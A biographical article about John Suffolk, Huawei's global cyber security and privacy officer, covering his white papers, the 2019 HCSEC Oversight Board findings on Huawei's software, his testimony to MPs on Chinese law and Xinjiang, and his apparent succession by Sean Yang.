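Suffolk ran Huawei's security strategy worldwide and reported to its founder, Ren Zhengfei. He also argued the company's case in public, mainly that buyers should judge every supplier by the same tests, whatever its nationality. In 2019 he had to answer British findings of serious defects in Huawei's software, and MPs questioned him about Chinese law and human rights abuses in Xinjiang. As far as dated sources show, he last appeared in the post in June 2021. By April 2025 another executive, Sean Yang, had almost the same title.

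### The post

Suffolk was based at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and reported directly to Ren, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Appoints a High Profile Security Officer* (2011). In *Cyber Security Perspectives*, Suffolk (2012) reprinted the policy that Ren had issued the year before to define the job. The security officer would develop the security strategy and supervise how every department and subsidiary carried it out in research and development, the supply chain, sales, delivery and technical services. He would also deal with governments and customers. A Global Cyber Security Committee had to ratify the strategy. Deputy chairman Ken Hu led the committee, and Suffolk was a member.

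Suffolk had firmer backing than he'd had in Whitehall, because the committee could settle a dispute over security and change the business without consulting anyone else. But product teams still had to allow for weak customer demand for security when deciding what to spend on research and security, according to IT World Canada's *Huawei security and privacy chief calls for government collaboration*. An undated Huawei presentation lists more than 2,000 full-time security staff and an office that handled detailed planning and audits for Suffolk.

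His role was managerial rather than technical. He told MPs in 2019 that he was "not a telecommunications expert" but an expert in securing a business, from its staff to its suppliers. He would call in a specialist for a subject such as cryptography.

Suffolk was still Global Cyber Security Officer in December 2014, but in March 2019 he introduced himself as Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer (GSPO).

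### The white papers

Huawei published three white papers under Suffolk's name, in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but they were collective work. In the second, *Cyber Security Perspectives* (2013), he described his role as editing what colleagues had written and thanked more than two dozen of them. Andy Purdy, Huawei's security officer in the United States, wrote a later paper, *The Global Cyber Security Challenge* (2016), and listed Suffolk among those who had helped.

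McAllister (2012) reported that the first paper came out as Huawei executives prepared to testify to the US Congress about whether their equipment threatened American security. In it, Suffolk argued that nationality was a poor guide to risk. About 70 per cent of Huawei's components came from outside mainland China, and American suppliers provided 32 per cent. Ericsson, Cisco and other rivals made much of their equipment in China. He concluded that the term "foreign developed" had become meaningless, and that a rule based on where a supplier had its headquarters would be ineffective and discriminatory.

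Quoting a Microsoft paper, he also argued that building a back door (a hidden way into its equipment) would be against a supplier's own interests, because it would lose customers everywhere, including at home, once someone discovered it. He proposed international standards, with independent checks that every supplier's products met them.

Two academics who gave evidence to MPs just before Suffolk in June 2019 addressed this argument. Professor Zugenmaier largely agreed with him, saying that governments should set requirements for the quality of security rather than rely on the country named on the box. Professor Martin accepted that supply chains were global, but objected that whoever designs and builds a system is always better placed to know where its flaws are.

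Suffolk's 2012 list of threats to technology companies included a government directing a supplier to act against another state. But inspection is a better defence against accidental flaws than against deliberate ones, because whoever planted a deliberate flaw would try to hide it. Suffolk told MPs he did not expect inspectors to find every problem.

The 2013 paper described Huawei's internal checks under the motto "Assume nothing, believe no one, check everything". Suffolk complained that buyers and suppliers faced too many competing standards. He also criticised governments that shut out foreign companies on security grounds while buying "zero-day exploits", which are attacks on flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. Hu said in a foreword that no government had ever asked Huawei to change its products or hand over data on anyone.

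The third paper, *Cyber Security Perspectives* (2014), listed 100 requirements for buyers to raise with suppliers, such as whether the supplier had a board committee on security and whether directors were personally accountable. Suffolk's team drew the requirements from customers' questions and more than 1,200 standards, articles and guides. Suffolk reasoned that suppliers would invest more in security if buyers consistently demanded it. The EastWest Institute agreed to develop the list further.

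The list gave buyers a practical starting point, but it also suited Huawei. Suffolk arranged it around the company's own processes, and Huawei already had the kind of board committee it recommended. He kept most of the questions non-technical, so a supplier could have answered many of them well while writing poor code.

In an interview with IT World Canada, apparently at Huawei's April 2019 analyst summit, Suffolk said that only a small proportion of customers put security requirements in their bidding documents. He blamed governments for not setting a minimum standard. He said nobody could put "$10 worth of security into $1 device", so governments and industry should decide which devices needed the protection, giving a hospital's wireless insulin pumps as an example. He wanted legislation modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that sets a detailed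 framework but lets companies use their own judgement within it.

### The statement of March 2019

Suffolk again argued against judging suppliers by nationality in *John Suffolk's Statement at the Huawei Press Conference on March 7, 2019*. He claimed an "unblemished track record" over 30 years in helping customers protect their systems and data. He said that some suppliers had published more than 30,000 vulnerabilities in 2017 and 2018, and that nine of the ten companies with the most were American. He also listed well-known attacks and data breaches, including the WannaCry malware and the Equifax data theft, and said that Huawei was not responsible for any of them.

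These figures are weak evidence that Huawei's products were safer, because a company that looks hard for flaws and reports them openly will publish more flaws than a company that does not. The breaches also did not address the main American concern, that China might use Huawei's equipment for spying.

Suffolk admitted that Huawei's code was not perfect. He presented outside scrutiny as the company's strength, calling Huawei "the most open, transparent and scrutinised company in the world". Three weeks later, the British officials responsible for some of that scrutiny published their latest findings.

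### The Oversight Board's findings

The Oversight Board of HCSEC, the evaluation centre in Banbury, reported each year on what the centre found in Huawei's equipment. On 28 March 2019 the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, according to *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

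The HCSEC Oversight Board also found "no material progress" on problems it had raised in 2018, so official criticism had begun before Suffolk claimed an unblemished record. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of equipment already in use. Future products would be hard to manage safely until Huawei fixed the underlying faults in its processes, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei making no progress on addressing security concerns*.

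Huawei accepted the criticism. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), the company said that the previous November its directors had approved a programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. Suffolk cited the same sum to Computer Weekly in April and said that Huawei would present its high-level plan to the British government in June. IT World Canada reported the figure as $2.5 billion without explaining the difference.

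He also cited the report to support his wider argument. He told IT World Canada that the British had found "no malfeasance", and advised the UK to agree a standard with its European partners and apply it to all suppliers. The board's view on state interference supports him on the defects it found, but does not cover what China might ask of Huawei in future.

MPs pressed him on the findings in June. Suffolk said Huawei kept several versions of the same code because customers in poorer countries ran equipment that was 10 or 15 years old. He said cleaning up the code too quickly could bring down networks that served more than three billion people. Another Huawei executive, Ryan Ding, had said that results would take three to five years. Suffolk said this was the time needed for every product used in Britain, and that the first were already back at the evaluation centre. When the committee's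 chair, Norman Lamb, asked whether Huawei had failed to communicate its progress or had not made enough, Suffolk said, "I think it is both."

The next report gave him little support. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) found "limited progress" during 2019, where the previous report had found none, and left its level of assurance unchanged.

### The Commons hearing of June 2019

Suffolk appeared alone before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 10 June 2019. Parliament's transcript shows that most of the hostile questions were about China rather than software.

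Julian Lewis, chair of the Defence Committee, asked Suffolk about China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask organisations for "necessary support, assistance and co-operation". Suffolk first replied that no Chinese law obliged Huawei to work with the government "on anything whatsoever". That was too sweeping, as he had just said that all of China's laws applied to every company there. He then said only that the law did not require Huawei to do anything that weakened its security. Lewis called this "entirely unbelievable".

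Suffolk supported the narrower claim with legal advice. Huawei had consulted professors of Chinese law and had the London law firm Clifford Chance check their view. It had also asked the Chinese government to clarify the law's scope, and he said the government had done so publicly. He conceded that no court had tested this reading. The reading therefore depended heavily on assurances from the Chinese government, whose intentions the MPs doubted.

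He also said that neither China nor any other government had ever asked Huawei to weaken its products, and that the company would rather close than give in to pressure it felt was wrong. But he accepted that a capable government could break into most systems, including Huawei's.

Suffolk was less clear about official requests for information. Darren Jones asked whether Huawei would comply if a country's law entitled the authorities to information. Suffolk called the question hypothetical, then agreed that the company "of course" complied with lawful interception (legally authorised monitoring of communications). Jones told him that such answers created distrust.

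| Other questions from MPs | Suffolk's reply |
|---|---|
| Can Huawei reach British equipment remotely? | Only if the network operator allows it, through a support centre in Romania |
| Could Huawei insert flaws through software updates between inspections? | Attackers have easier routes, operators control updates, and Huawei limits what each engineer can reach |
| Who owns the company? | About 96,000 of its employees |
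| Did Sun Yafang, its former chairwoman, work for China's Ministry of State Security? | He thought that she had once had a role there |
| Did the state-owned China Development Bank lend Huawei $40 billion? | No. The bank offered loans to Huawei's customers, who had used less than a tenth of $30 billion in ten years |
| Would Huawei sign a "no-spy" agreement with a government? | Yes, but no international standard for one existed |

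The sharpest exchanges concerned Xinjiang, a region of western China. Lamb cited a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, alleging that Huawei supplied and assisted the region's Public Security Bureau and giving an estimate of 1.5 million people detained. Suffolk replied that Huawei's contracts were with other companies, which typically bought data centres or storage from it and built them into their own systems. He said he knew of no controls Huawei had over how its partner there dealt with the Chinese state.

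Asked whether this made Huawei complicit, Suffolk said that the company operated within the law of each of the 170 countries where it did business, and that governments should decide what was right or wrong. He acknowledged that ethics and law differ, but said that for Huawei "the law defines the ethics". Lewis asked whether China's one-party state was repressive. When Suffolk replied that he had no view, even a personal one, Lewis called him "a moral vacuum", which he denied. Lewis and Graham Stringer compared Huawei to companies that had supplied the Nazi gas chambers, and Suffolk repeated that Huawei complied with the law.

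One argument for Suffolk's position is that a supplier that applied its own moral code in 170 countries would be overriding decisions that belong to their governments. But the MPs objected that a repressive government can make abuse legal, and a company whose only test is legality then has no reason to refuse. Suffolk did not answer this objection, and he did not apply the test consistently. He said that Huawei condemned human rights abuse wherever it occurred and would close rather than do something it felt was wrong, but both statements require moral judgement that he said was not the company's to make.

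After the hearing, the committee told the government that it saw no technical grounds for excluding Huawei completely, though there might be geopolitical or ethical ones, according to Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*. In July 2020 the government barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and ordered them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, IT World Canada reported. In September 2026 Parliament had still to settle a broader measure. Ministers could limit the use of risky suppliers in critical infrastructure under changes proposed at a late stage to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Townsend (2026), in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*.

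### Views on AI

Artificial intelligence was a small part of what Suffolk said in public. His fullest remarks on the subject are in the undated GovInsider interview, which links to a Huawei white paper from September 2019 and so appeared no earlier than that. The interview is not evidence of what he thinks now.

He told GovInsider that AI ranged from "autonomous killing robots" to simple tools, and that Huawei was building it into its existing products rather than seeing it as a separate one. His examples were a phone that could recognise an object in a photograph and software that cut the time to set up a stable 5G network from months to a couple of weeks. AI could also, he said, save up to 20 per cent of electricity costs by reducing power when traffic was low.

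The use of AI closest to his own job was detecting faults and attacks. AI would monitor network activity and flag unusual behaviour for investigation, which he said could cut response times by up to 80 per cent. He gave no source for this figure, which describes the best case for his employer's products.

Suffolk also said that law tends to lag behind technology. He thought countries leading in digital innovation, such as Singapore, were well placed to start regulating AI. GovInsider reported that Huawei wanted policymakers to act immediately, to help companies grow and to prevent unexpected consequences. This matches his call for legislation on connected devices.

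Huawei's white paper *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection* (2019) came from Suffolk's office and a company research laboratory but was not published under his name. It covers the security and privacy problems that AI creates, Huawei's safeguards, and how to divide responsibility among those who develop and use AI.

### Does he still hold the post?

Suffolk probably no longer holds the post, but no announcement of his departure is known. His latest known dated appearance was at the opening of a Huawei security centre in Dongguan, China, which The Edge Singapore dated to 9 June 2021. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that he gave the closing speech and listed his title as Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer. He warned that the speed of technological change limited what standards could achieve, a more cautious view than he had taken in the white papers.

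Sean Yang, then director of the office that supported Suffolk, spoke at the same event. On 29 April 2025 The Peninsula's *Huawei to showcase AI-powered cybersecurity solutions as Lead Strategic Partner of GISEC* (2025) gave Yang's title as Global Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection Officer. Teletimes International's *Huawei highlights AI-powered cybersecurity solutions as lead strategic partner of GISEC GLOBAL* (2025) used the same title the following month. The title is nearly identical to Suffolk's, which suggests that Yang had succeeded him by then, but it does not show when, or whether Suffolk left Huawei or took another role there.

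Undated biographies online in 2026 still list Suffolk in the post. Singapore International Cyber Week calls him "President and Global Cyber Security & Privacy Officer". His World Economic Forum profile has the same title at the top, but the text below calls him "currently" Senior Vice-President and Global Cyber Security Officer, the title he used in 2014. Parts of that profile were therefore years out of date, and neither biography is good evidence that he still has the job.
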